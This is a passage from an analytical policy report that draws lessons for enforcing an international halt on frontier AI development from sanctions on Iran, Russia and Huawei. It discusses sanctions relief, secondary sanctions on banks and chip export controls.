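Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013. Inflation reached about 60 per cent on some estimates, well above the official figure, and car production fell by about 60 per cent for lack of imported parts. But the sanctions failed to deny Iran enrichment capacity on the most visible measure, the number of installed centrifuges, which nearly doubled over the same two years. Installation sped up towards the end of that period, with more than 1,800 machines added at Natanz between May and August 2013.

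On other measures they look slightly better. Only about 10,000 of the centrifuges were running in November 2013, and Davenport and colleagues found that the number operating at Natanz had hardly changed for a year and a half. Output of low-enriched uranium was also flat, at around 230 to 240 kg a month from early 2012 to late 2013. The Wisconsin Project calculated that each centrifuge did about a third of the work experts expected of the design. Trouble buying good materials abroad may partly explain this, but so may sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Iran may also have installed machines it did not yet need so that it would have something to give up.

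Iran's nuclear programme was cheap relative to its economy. A government that controls its own budget can protect funding for a few thousand engineers and two buildings while households and carmakers bear the losses from sanctions. Iran could also make its own centrifuges. A non-member without an advanced chip industry would be in a weaker position because it would have to import the equivalent machines.

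### Why Iran agreed to limits

The expansion stopped in the autumn of 2013. Between August and November Iran added four basic centrifuges and no advanced ones. On 24 November it signed an interim deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. From January 2014 it stopped installing centrifuges and enriching uranium to 20 per cent. In return, its remaining oil customers could keep buying at existing levels, and it received $700 million a month of its own oil money.

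The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. It moved about 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA supervision, which left 5,060 at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow, according to the Wisconsin Project. These limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Most international sanctions on Iran's oil and banks ended or lapsed on 16 January 2016.

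Barack Obama's administration credited the sanctions with bringing Iran into negotiations, and most American officials still do. They point to the order of events and to what Iran asked for. Trend (2013) reported that Hassan Rouhani, who became president in August 2013, had promised to end the nuclear stand-off quickly so that other countries would lift the sanctions. Iran's government would be unlikely to have made lifting the sanctions its main demand if it could have lived with them indefinitely.

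A second view gives more weight to Rouhani's election. Nelson (2013), reporting for the *Iran Times*, noted that the last pre-halt inspection ended two weeks after Rouhani took office, so observers attributed the change to him. Davenport and colleagues likewise read the pause as a political decision, and saw a new agreement on inspections as Rouhani keeping his word. But Nelson added that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would have had to approve the pause, and Khamenei had been in charge throughout the expansion. The election is also not a wholly separate explanation, because the state of the economy helped Rouhani win.

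Trita Parsi, an analyst who supported the deal and wrote a history of the negotiations, attributes it mainly to a change in the American position. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment. American officials met Iranians secretly in Oman in July 2012 and again in March 2013, when they indicated that the United States might accept a limited enrichment programme on Iranian soil. Both meetings took place before Rouhani's election, which is evidence that the change of president does not explain everything. The terms of 2013 and 2015 both allowed some enrichment, and hardly anyone seems to think Iran would have signed without that. Parsi's critics reply that Iran would not have settled for so little enrichment without the sanctions.

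These explanations are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. Sanctions gave Iran a reason to want a deal, the election brought in people who could negotiate one, and the American concession made the terms acceptable to Khamenei. The growth of the programme also influenced Washington, since zero enrichment was a much less realistic demand when Iran had 19,000 centrifuges than when it had 164. The evidence cannot settle whether weaker sanctions would have been enough, or whether stronger ones could have made Iran accept the original demand. The process took seven years from the first sanctions and almost two from the measures against oil.

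The United States could allow Iran 5,060 centrifuges because a year's warning was enough for its purposes. Members of a halt agreement could make a similar concession to a non-member, such as offering computing power for permitted uses, but they could not allow it even a small amount of frontier training without giving up the halt.

### The second test: American sanctions after 2018

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. He objected that it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups, and that its main limits would expire. Washington gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran, depending on the sector. On 5 November it restored the last of the suspended sanctions and listed more than 700 people, companies, aircraft and ships, according to the Congressional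 Research Service's *Iran* (2026). Eight buyers received new oil exemptions, but Washington ended them all in May 2019 to push exports towards zero.

Every other party to the agreement opposed the decision. The EU did not restore its own sanctions, and in August 2018 it extended its blocking statute, the 1996 law mentioned earlier, to cover the American ones. The statute forbids compliance with the listed sanctions, denies effect in the EU to foreign court rulings based on them, and lets companies sue for damages. European companies left Iran anyway. Total withdrew from a gas project worth nearly $5 billion, Renault suspended its plans for a car factory, Siemens took no new orders, and the shipping line Maersk stopped calling at Iranian ports. No EU country is known to have bought Iranian oil since.

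These companies made the same comparison as the bank in the earlier example, and the blocking statute did little to change the result. A company could also say it was leaving for ordinary commercial reasons, which made a breach hard to prove.

France, Germany and Britain then registered the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX) in January 2019 to create a payment channel that did not need the dollar. It was meant to match trades so that no money had to cross the border. A European company selling medical equipment to Iran would receive euros from a European company buying, say, Iranian pistachios, and a partner body in Iran would settle the other half in rials. This could work only if Iran sold enough to Europe to balance what it bought, and without oil sales it did not. INSTEX completed its first transaction in March 2020, for about $540,000 of medical equipment. It did no significant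 business after that, and its owners closed it in 2023.

The failure matters for a halt led by middle powers because the coalition would have to protect its banks from American retaliation. Europe's three largest economies could not protect their own companies, even with a law, a payment channel and full agreement on the goal.

Iran's economy suffered at least as much as it had before 2015. Output fell by about 8 per cent in the year to March 2020. The rial fell from around 35,000 to the dollar under the agreement to 150,000 by November 2018 and 300,000 by the end of 2021, when inflation was about 45 per cent. This economic damage alone did not produce concessions from Iran.

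Iran instead expanded its nuclear programme. It waited a year, apparently hoping that Europe would replace the lost benefits, then began to exceed the agreement's limits one by one in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped the extra inspections that the agreement required. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent. By early 2022 it needed only about a month to make enough material for one bomb. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* reports that by early 2025 advanced centrifuges outnumbered the old type among the machines in production, and notes that Iran will keep the knowledge it gained from building them.

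The two periods differ in several ways, so comparing them is an imperfect test. American demands after 2018 were much wider and included an end to all enrichment. China no longer reduced its purchases under an agreed rule. The United States had also just abandoned a deal that Iran was keeping. Even so, the comparison rules out the simplest explanation of 2013, that enough economic pain leads to compliance regardless of what is offered in return.

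### Relief that can be taken away

Sanctions relief is a stream of benefits over time, and the target has to judge how long it will last. Suppose it is worth *R* a year and there is a chance *d* each year that the other side withdraws it. If the first year is certain, the expected total is

*R* / *d*

If sanctions relief is worth $20 billion a year and the annual risk of withdrawal is 5 per cent, the expected total is $400 billion. If the risk is 25 per cent, it is $80 billion. The offer on paper is the same in both cases, but a government might sensibly accept the first and refuse the second. These figures are invented, but the actual relief under the 2015 agreement lasted less than three years.

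American law makes *d* high. Obama lifted the sanctions mainly by waiving them, and a president has to renew many of the waivers every few months. Ending the sanctions permanently required more than Iran's compliance with the nuclear limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, for example, a president who wants to end most of the 2010 law must certify that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has given up ballistic missiles. Under the agreement, the administration was to ask Congress for repeal after eight years, but Congress could refuse.

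The relief was also worth less than its terms suggested while it lasted. Oil exports recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day and the economy grew by around 7 per cent a year, but most large international banks stayed away because they still could not clear dollars for Iran, remembered the fines, and feared that the sanctions would return. Iran Air ordered 80 aircraft from Boeing, but none had arrived when the Treasury revoked the licence in 2018. Banks' fear of future sanctions can thus reduce the value of relief that is still in force.

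The negotiators had worked hard to guard against the opposite risk, that Iran would take the relief and cheat. Any party that found Iran in serious breach could go to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. This "snapback" is an elegant answer to the veto problem that a halt agreement would face. But it applied only to Iranian breaches, and the agreement included no comparable penalty for the United States if it left.

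Iran had some protection against losing sanctions relief because it had kept its centrifuges in storage and could restart them, as it later did. A non-member could not restart chips it had destroyed, so it would presumably want a better guarantee before destroying them. Members could pay in instalments as the project shut down, like the monthly $700 million of the interim deal, so that neither side gave much more than it had received. They could also pass sanctions laws whose only condition for repeal was the end of frontier training. Neither step would bind a later government that wanted to leave the agreement.

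The nuclear deal became harder to restore after the United States left it in 2018. The first Trump administration used terrorism powers to sanction many Iranian economic bodies again, including the central bank in September 2019. When President Joe Biden opened indirect talks in 2021, Iran wanted those sanctions removed and asked for an assurance that the next president would not leave the deal again. Biden could not give one, and the talks failed.

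### Strikes, snapback and war, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 China was buying about nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports. Much of the oil went to small independent refineries that had little business in the United States and paid in renminbi through small banks. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has added more than 1,100 names in dozens of countries to its sanctions lists over Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran has kept exporting oil despite these listings. Secondary sanctions had worked on Total and Maersk because those companies had a great deal to lose, but by this stage the sanctions had, in effect, left Iran mostly with customers that had very little to lose.

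Iran had by then accumulated more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level that the UK government (2026) says no other country without nuclear weapons has reached. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that this stock, if enriched further, would be enough for up to eight warheads. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran while American and Iranian negotiators were still in talks. The fighting lasted 12 days and ended with American air strikes on the nuclear sites. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed facilities.

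Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China could not block the snapback, as its designers intended, but they have refused to recognise the result and argue that the three European countries had lost the right to use it. The dispute continued in 2026, when the Security Council had to vote on whether even to hold a briefing about the sanctions. The motion passed by 11 to 2, according to the UW Law Library's *UN Sanctions on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). In 2025 the World Bank expected Iran's output to fall by 2.3 per cent in 2026, partly because of the renewed sanctions, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Parliament Library publishes Iran 2026 outlook briefing* (2026).

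The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during another round of talks. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. In March the Trump administration loosened its sanctions on Iranian oil to try to hold down prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump administration loosens sanctions on Iran*. Iran had made no concessions in return, and it had learned that the United States, too, would accept only so much economic harm.

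A ceasefire on 8 April led to a memorandum of understanding in June. It offered Iran an immediate right to sell oil, permission for a $300 billion reconstruction fund, and an end to all American sanctions as part of a final agreement. The Treasury issued the oil licence on 22 June, to run until 21 August. Within days the two sides were arguing over Iran's frozen money, and Iran was firing on ships in the strait again. The Treasury revoked the licence on 7 July. Iranian negotiators weighing the next American offer can look to that revocation as well as the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018.

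On 13 July the United States reimposed a naval blockade. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, found that traders in August were offering fewer Iranian cargoes to China and asking higher prices. Gnana (2026), in *China’s Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*, attributed part of the pressure to sanctions, but the timing suggests that the blockade caused most of it, and years of sanctions listings had not stopped the trade with China.

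The two governments reached no final agreement by the deadline of 17 August, and American and Iranian accounts of the diplomacy have varied from week to week since then. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described renewed contacts after the American midterm elections. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President JD Vance, who had been involved in the talks, to domestic work. The next day the IAEA reported that vehicles were regularly visiting the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium. It asked for access to count the uranium (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Iran's security chief has said that the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

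Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that his country was still willing to negotiate but did not trust the United States. In Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he asks Washington either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take steps to build confidence before technical talks begin.

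## Russia, 2022 to 2026: frozen reserves and pressure on third-country banks

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within about a week the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and their allies had frozen much of the Russian central bank's money, cut off several large banks and banned exports of advanced technology. Comparable pressure on Iran had taken six years to build. Russia was also a far bigger target, with the world's fourth-largest economy by purchasing power. China, India, Turkey and most other developing economies did not join the sanctions, and from late 2023 the United States tried to restrict Russia's trade by putting pressure on their banks.

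### The first months

A central bank keeps most of its reserves as foreign bonds and deposits, in accounts at other central banks and at securities depositories abroad. Russia had about $640 billion. The coalition froze roughly half of it by forbidding those institutions to carry out the Russian central bank's instructions. Russia still owns the bonds, most of which are at the Belgian depository Euroclear, but it cannot sell them to pay for imports or support the rouble. It can still use its gold, which it stores at home, and its renminbi.

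Russia had prepared for American sanctions more than for European ones. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, its central bank moved much of its money out of dollars, partly into euros. Garofalo found that private lenders also shifted toward euros, and that dollar loans to Russian borrowers came to cost about half a percentage point more than comparable euro loans because sanctions might interrupt payment. Holding euros gave Russia's central bank no protection once the EU joined the freeze.

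The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar to about 120 in two weeks. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent, the government made exporters sell 80 per cent of their foreign earnings for roubles, and new rules limited how many dollars people could withdraw or send abroad. By April the rouble had regained its pre-war value.

These controls worked because foreign currency kept arriving. The coalition had exempted energy payments, European countries were still buying Russian oil and gas at very high prices, and Russia's imports had collapsed. Russia's current-account surplus, roughly its foreign earnings minus its foreign spending, reached a record high in the second quarter of 2022, according to Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022). For the whole year it was about $230 billion, around three-quarters of the sum the coalition had frozen. Members of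 a halt agreement would have the same problem with any non-member whose exports they cannot easily do without.

Foreign lending to the Russian government largely stopped. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Finland, reports that the government's foreign debt fell by 70 per cent between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. Lenders outside the coalition did not replace the lost money, so the government paid for the war from taxes and by borrowing in roubles.

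### What a sanctioned bank loses

Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, measured how much access to foreign payments a bank loses under sanctions. They used data on each bank's correspondents by currency and country to compare the same banks before and after governments sanctioned them between 2021 and 2025. Most of the newly sanctioned banks were Russian.

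| Currency | Banks with a correspondent before sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar | 87% | 28% |
| Euro | 85% | 22% |
| Pound | 53% | 9% |

These shares, from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, cover only banks that report at least one correspondent. A bank that lost every account is not counted, so the true loss may be larger. But some banks may have stopped publishing accounts they still use, which would make the true loss smaller.

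Banks that kept access to the dollar often relied on intermediaries in third countries. The number of steps needed to reach banks in their country's main trading partners typically rose by about a third. Each extra bank in the chain charges a fee, runs its own checks and may refuse the payment.

Matvos and Neiman found that unsanctioned Russian banks lost correspondents too, probably because foreign banks feared further sanctions or did not want the cost of checking. The Russian banks turned to the renminbi. In Belarus, which came under similar sanctions, the dollar or euro offered the shortest payment route to more than 80 per cent of foreign financial institutions in 2021. By 2025 the figure was less than half, and the renminbi accounted for about 20 per cent, more than the dollar. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the renminbi's share rose by only about one percentage point, so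 the sanctions have not yet driven other countries away from the dollar.

The effect on trade varied much more by country. Jiao estimated that after the first removals of Russian banks from SWIFT, US exports to Russia fell by 53 per cent and EU exports by 24 per cent, beyond the direct effect of export controls. Chinese exports to Russia fell by less than 5 per cent. Jiao attributed the milder effect on countries outside the coalition partly to payment in their own currencies, especially the renminbi.

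### The December 2023 order

By 2023 much of what Russia's arms industry bought abroad came through traders in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Sanctioning the traders had limited effect, because the owner of a small trading company can close it and open another. But the traders all needed banks, which were fewer and had far more to lose from sanctions.

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let the Treasury penalise any foreign bank that handled a significant transaction for certain sanctioned Russians or for Russia's "military-industrial base". The Treasury could impose the usual penalties of closing or restricting a bank's correspondent account or freezing its assets. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), the order was new in that a bank could be penalised without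 knowing what it had done.

The Iranian rules described earlier punished only banks that acted knowingly. Without that condition, a bank that checks its customers carefully can no longer bring *p*, the chance of losing its dollar access, down to almost zero, because it may still miss a hidden buyer. Its safest course is to refuse Russian business altogether. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military-industrial base to include nearly everyone it had blocked under its main Russia programme. This included Sberbank and VTB, Russia's two largest banks, so even payments for ordinary goods could put a foreign bank at risk.

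Turkish banks reacted within weeks, cutting ties with Russian banks and closing the accounts of Russian companies, according to bne IntelliNews' *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions*. Turkey's exports to Russia in January 2024 were $631 million, 39 per cent lower than a year earlier (Ukrainska Pravda, *Türkiye cuts exports to Russia by one-third amid US sanctions threat*, 2024). The fall for the first half of the year was 28 per cent (Economichna Pravda, *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%*, 2024).

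Most of that fall cannot have come from the goods that worried US officials. Turkey sent $158 million of high-priority goods to Russia and five of its neighbours in the first nine months of 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Turkish exports of military-tied goods to Russia skyrocket*, but its total exports to Russia dropped by about $400 million in January 2024 alone. Shipments of electronics and electrical equipment fell by 49 per cent, and shipments of fresh fruit and vegetables fell by 20 per cent. This looks like large-scale overcompliance, although some of the change may have had other causes.

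China's large state banks became cautious even though their government supported Russia politically and had passed a law against complying with foreign sanctions. By May 2024, Bank of China, China Construction Bank and ICBC were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms, according to media reports collected in *Putin goes to China; US sanctions affect Chinese and Russian bilateral trade* (2024), published by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Many Chinese banks had also stopped taking renminbi payments from Russia. As under the Iranian rules, banks could face sanctions even for payments that avoided the dollar.

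*Russia's weak spot*, by Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, covers payments and customs data up to September 2024. Chinese exports to Russia fell by double-digit percentages year on year in March and April, then recovered, and in August were 10 per cent higher than a year earlier. Also in August, banks in the United Arab Emirates began rejecting payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian. The Emirates do not report their exports to Russia, so the effect on that trade is unknown. Russia's total imports were $187 billion in the first eight months of 2024, down from $203 billion in the same months of 2023.

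A comparison with the previous year cannot isolate the effect of the order. Chinese car sales to Russia boomed in 2023 because buyers wanted to get ahead of a tax change, so some decline was likely anyway. But sales of lathes, machining centres and excavators also fell, which fits the purpose of the order better. An American official told Reuters that shipments of high-priority goods to Russia through Hong Kong fell by 28 per cent between January and May 2024, and those through mainland China by 19 per cent (The Standard, *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*). The official had an interest in reporting success, but the timing matches the customs data.

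### How payments recovered

Small Chinese banks near the Russian border took over some of the business. Like Bank of Kunlun in the Iranian case, they had few foreign operations and little need for dollars. The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024) cited a Reuters report that the two countries had set up this channel after President Putin visited Beijing in May. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński thought the small banks lacked the staff and resources to replace the large ones. Importers also paid through subsidiaries and agents in third countries, and some used cryptocurrency, cash or barter.

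Large Russian companies could pay for the lawyers and agents that this required, so smaller importers suffered most. Many got their money back weeks after sending it. Even so, monthly Chinese exports to Russia reached a record $11.25 billion in September 2024, according to the China-Russia Report's *China's militarily-sensitive exports to Russia are evolving*, partly because car dealers were stocking up before another rise in duties. The order thus interrupted trade with China for a few months and trade with Turkey for longer.

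Payment in other currencies grew quickly throughout the war. Russia took payment in renminbi for 0.4 per cent of its exports before the invasion and for more than a third by mid-2024. bne IntelliNews' *Economic warfare and the rise of Russia's shadow finance* estimated that by late 2024 Russia conducted about 82 per cent of its foreign trade in roubles or in the currencies of countries it considered friendly.

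These currencies are useful only if the holder can spend them. During 2023, Russian oil exporters accumulated rupees worth about $40 billion in Indian banks because India bought much more from Russia than it sold to Russia. Russia later used most of the money, partly by investing in India. Congress had imposed a similar restriction on Iran in 2013, but Russia's resulted from unbalanced trade.

Chinese banks are still wary. In June 2026 a senior Sberbank executive complained that payments needed many more intermediaries, which often rejected them without explanation (South China Morning Post, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*, 2026). Slow and unreliable payments have made trade between the two countries more expensive but have not stopped it from growing. After shrinking in 2025, it grew by more than 20 per cent in both directions in the first half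 of 2026 (BOFIT, *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half*, 2026).

In *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, Funke and Wende (2025) take a more favourable view of secondary sanctions. They simulated trade between three economies, with loopholes and countermeasures, and found that targeted secondary sanctions substantially impeded Russia's imports of critical technology. Unlike customs data, a simulation can separate the effect of the sanctions from that of other events in 2024. But the result depends on how easily the modelled firms can find another bank, and many real firms in China found one within months.

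### Chips, machine tools and other battlefield goods

The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan keep a joint list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs most for weapons, including processors, radio equipment, ball bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Their direct exports of these goods to Russia nearly stopped. In November 2023, EU exports to Russia of these and other economically critical goods were at 2 per cent of their pre-war volume, according to EconPol's *Impacts of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (2024).

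The amount Russia obtained elsewhere is harder to establish because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022. For *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) of the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute added up the sales to Russia that its trading partners reported. They estimate that their data cover 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's imports. By value, Russia's purchases of the listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period, although its arms industry needed more of them than before. China's share rose from 25–30 per cent to 75–85 per cent. Russia bought more machine tools after the controls than before, however, mostly from China.

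A second study, *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), uses Russian customs records from before and after the invasion to compare goods that a given country had banned with goods that it had not. The bans covered 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Relative to other trade, imports of the banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55 per cent on average, and by 72 per cent by December 2023. Imports of the same goods from countries friendly to Russia rose by almost 150 per cent. Imports of the banned goods from all sources combined fell by 27 per cent, so rerouting made up for about half of the loss.

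Other studies found that more of the lost supply had been replaced. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) calculated that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced two-thirds of strategic products. *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (Astrov, Teti and colleagues, 2024) put Russia's supply of high-priority goods in 2023 at between 60 and 170 per cent of the 2021 level, depending on the product, but found that Russia had switched to lower-quality suppliers. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. A count of products gives a simple connector the same weight as an advanced processor, while a total by value can fall sharply even if most products have recovered.

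Values can also mislead because prices changed. If spending on a product changes by a factor *s* and the quantity by a factor *v*, the average price changes by

*s* / *v*

Chinese sales of ball bearings to Russia, for example, rose by 76 per cent in value between 2021 and 2024 while the volume fell by 13 per cent (Ukrinform, *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*), so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2).

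Estimates of the price rise vary widely. A Bank of Finland study, reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by an average of 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid. Across all of Russia's suppliers, they put the mark-up over world prices at below 50 per cent for most of the war. They warn that the results depend heavily on method. They also found no immediate rise in the Chinese mark-up after the December 2023 order. Customs prices may not include fees to payment agents, but this finding is still evidence against the idea that the banks' refusals quickly made the goods scarcer.

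Studies also disagree about the role of re-export countries. Egorov and colleagues attribute almost all the extra imports from friendly countries to rerouting, and about two-thirds of the increase to goods made by sanctioning countries. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that the coalition's exporters were diverting the listed battlefield goods on a large scale through Russia's customs union with Kazakhstan, Armenia and others. Network equipment was the clearest exception. They suspect that many processors come through Hong Kong, but Hong Kong imports so many chips for other buyers that the Russian share is hard to identify. Goguadze (2026) explains in *EU Policy Engagement on Advanced Conventional Weapons and Sanctions Compliance* that EU sanctions generally do not bind companies based outside the EU, so European exporters have to write bans on re-export into their contracts.

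A frontier AI project would probably find this kind of trade less useful than Russia's arms makers do. A missile needs a modest number of chips, often old designs that thousands of distributors sell, while a large training run needs many thousands of recent processors that work together, and few companies make them. Higher prices would be a weaker barrier. At four times the normal price, the $400 million server order in the earlier example would cost $1.6 billion, which a government that hoped to win a race to superintelligence would probably pay. A coalition would therefore have to limit the number of chips that got through rather than rely on raising their price.

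### Oil income, Rosneft and Lukoil

The coalition was slower to act against oil. The EU banned seaborne Russian crude in December 2022 and refined products in February 2023. To avoid a world shortage, the G7 and the EU still let their shippers and insurers carry Russian oil to other countries if it sold below a price cap, initially $60 a barrel. Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers that did not use Western services. Between 2023 and 2025 its oil sold for an average of $14 a barrel less than comparable North Sea oil, according to Simola, partly because India and China knew Russia had few other customers. Silicon Continent's *The sanctions that saved Putin* argues that the delay in 2022 gave Russia the time it needed to find tankers, buyers and ways to be paid.

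On 22 October 2025 the United States froze the assets of Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and exposed their foreign customers to secondary sanctions. The measures took full effect on 21 November (FREE Policy Briefs, *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil*). Early evidence suggested that they reduced export volumes as well as prices. The table shows Russia's oil export earnings.

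| Month | Oil export earnings | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $12.9 billion | The United States announces the sanctions |
| November 2025 | $11.0 billion | The sanctions take effect |
| June 2026 | $15.8 billion | Oil prices are high because of the Iran war |
| July 2026 | $13.8 billion | Ukrainian attacks cut refinery output; prices ease |
| September 2026 | $17.5 billion | Prices rise again |
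| October 2026 | $21.1 billion | Russian oil averages $103 a barrel |

The 2025 figures come from *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2025), the June and July figures from its August 2026 edition (Dodonov and colleagues), and the September and October figures from KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026). The November 2025 figure was the lowest of the war up to then. The war with Iran pushed up prices from late February 2026. According to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026), it also discouraged governments from removing more oil from the market, so they did not adopt stronger measures against Russian energy. By October, Russia's income from all fossil fuel exports was the highest since December 2022 (Wickenden, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, 2026).

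The Russian budget gained much less than the exporters. Its oil and gas revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 17 per cent lower than a year earlier, despite higher prices. The Insider's *Russia's oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes this to a stronger rouble and to lower output and exports after Ukrainian attacks. The state also compensates refiners for selling fuel at home below the export price, and these payments rise with export prices. By the end of October the deficit had reached 5.2 trillion roubles, of the 7.3 trillion planned for the year. But in November oil and gas revenue was 45 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026).

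Drone attacks and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz therefore explain more of the changes in 2026 than the American sanctions do. The United States had sanctioned the two companies just after President Trump called off a planned summit with Putin. An American peace plan of November 2025 then offered to lift sanctions in stages and would have given Russia the rest of the Donetsk region. Russia took part in talks over the following months but was still fighting in December 2026. In July 2026 the EU agreed its 21st package of sanctions and the US Senate passed a bill to strengthen American sanctions, according to *Sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

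### Did the sanctions limit the war?

Those who think the sanctions limited the war rely mainly on evidence about Russian firms. Egorov and colleagues matched the customs records to the accounts of more than 2 million companies. Companies that had imported the banned goods before the war lost 14 per cent of their revenue relative to others, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent. The value of the government contracts they won fell by 31 per cent. Firms in the military supply chain suffered similar losses, so the state did not fully protect even its own suppliers. These results cover the period only to the end of 2023, before the pressure on foreign banks could have had much effect.

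*Sanctions Against Russia* (Perrotta Berlin, 2026) accepts that the sanctions failed to deter aggression but says they restricted Russia's revenue, technology and room for financial manoeuvre. The economy has weakened, growing by 1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, with inflation at 6.9 per cent and the central bank's interest rate at 14 per cent.

By contrast, *Why is Russia so resilient to sanctions?* (2026) argues that Western measures can hardly explain the slowdown, and points to the high interest rates the central bank set to fight inflation. The two causes overlap because sanctions raised import prices, which added to inflation, though war spending probably added more. Simola puts government support for the economy between 2022 and 2025 at 12 to 13 per cent of GDP. She also describes how sanctions unintentionally left Russian banks with more money to lend. Wealthy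 Russians used to send large sums abroad, but the risk of sanctions, together with Russia's own capital controls, kept more of that money at home.

Sanctions have raised the cost of the war for Russia and reduced its supply of many components, by roughly a quarter to a half on the broader measures. There is little sign that they changed its decision to fight. Simola, who favours stronger sanctions, concludes that the costs have not been high enough to stop the war and that Ukraine still depends on money and weapons from its allies.

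The threat of sanctions had also failed to prevent the invasion. Western governments warned Russia for months that an attack would bring severe penalties, but they did not publicly threaten to freeze the central bank's reserves. In March 2022, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said nobody could have predicted the freeze. A clear threat might have deterred Russia more, but it would also have given the central bank time to move the money.

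## Huawei, 2018 to 2026: sanctions on a single technology company

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, is the closest precedent for sanctions on a single AI developer. Unlike a state, it had no tax revenue or oil exports to fall back on, and like a frontier AI project, it needed advanced chips that only a few foreign factories could make. The United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019, with limited effect. In 2020 the United States extended the controls to foreign chip factories, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter the following year. By 2024 its revenue had almost recovered, and Huawei is now China's leading designer of AI chips.

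### From bank records to the Entity List

The case against Huawei began with dealings in Iran. In 2012 and 2013, Reuters reported that Skycom, which it said had close ties to Huawei, had offered an Iranian customer at least €1.3 million worth of embargoed Hewlett-Packard equipment. The later criminal case rested partly on those reports, according to The Jerusalem Post. Skycom was registered in Hong Kong but worked mainly in Iran, and the U.S. Justice Department's indictment describes it as Huawei's Iranian subsidiary.

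HSBC, one of Huawei's banks, asked Huawei to explain its relationship with Skycom. Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, met an HSBC executive in 2013 and presented Skycom as an ordinary business partner. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution* records that she later accepted this was misleading. HSBC had good reason to cooperate with American authorities, having paid them $1.9 billion in 2012 over money laundering and sanctions failures, and in 2017 it gave prosecutors the results of an internal inquiry into the Huawei accounts. The bank thus contributed mainly information, and a halt coalition could similarly use banks to find out who supplies a project, even where it could not stop the payments.

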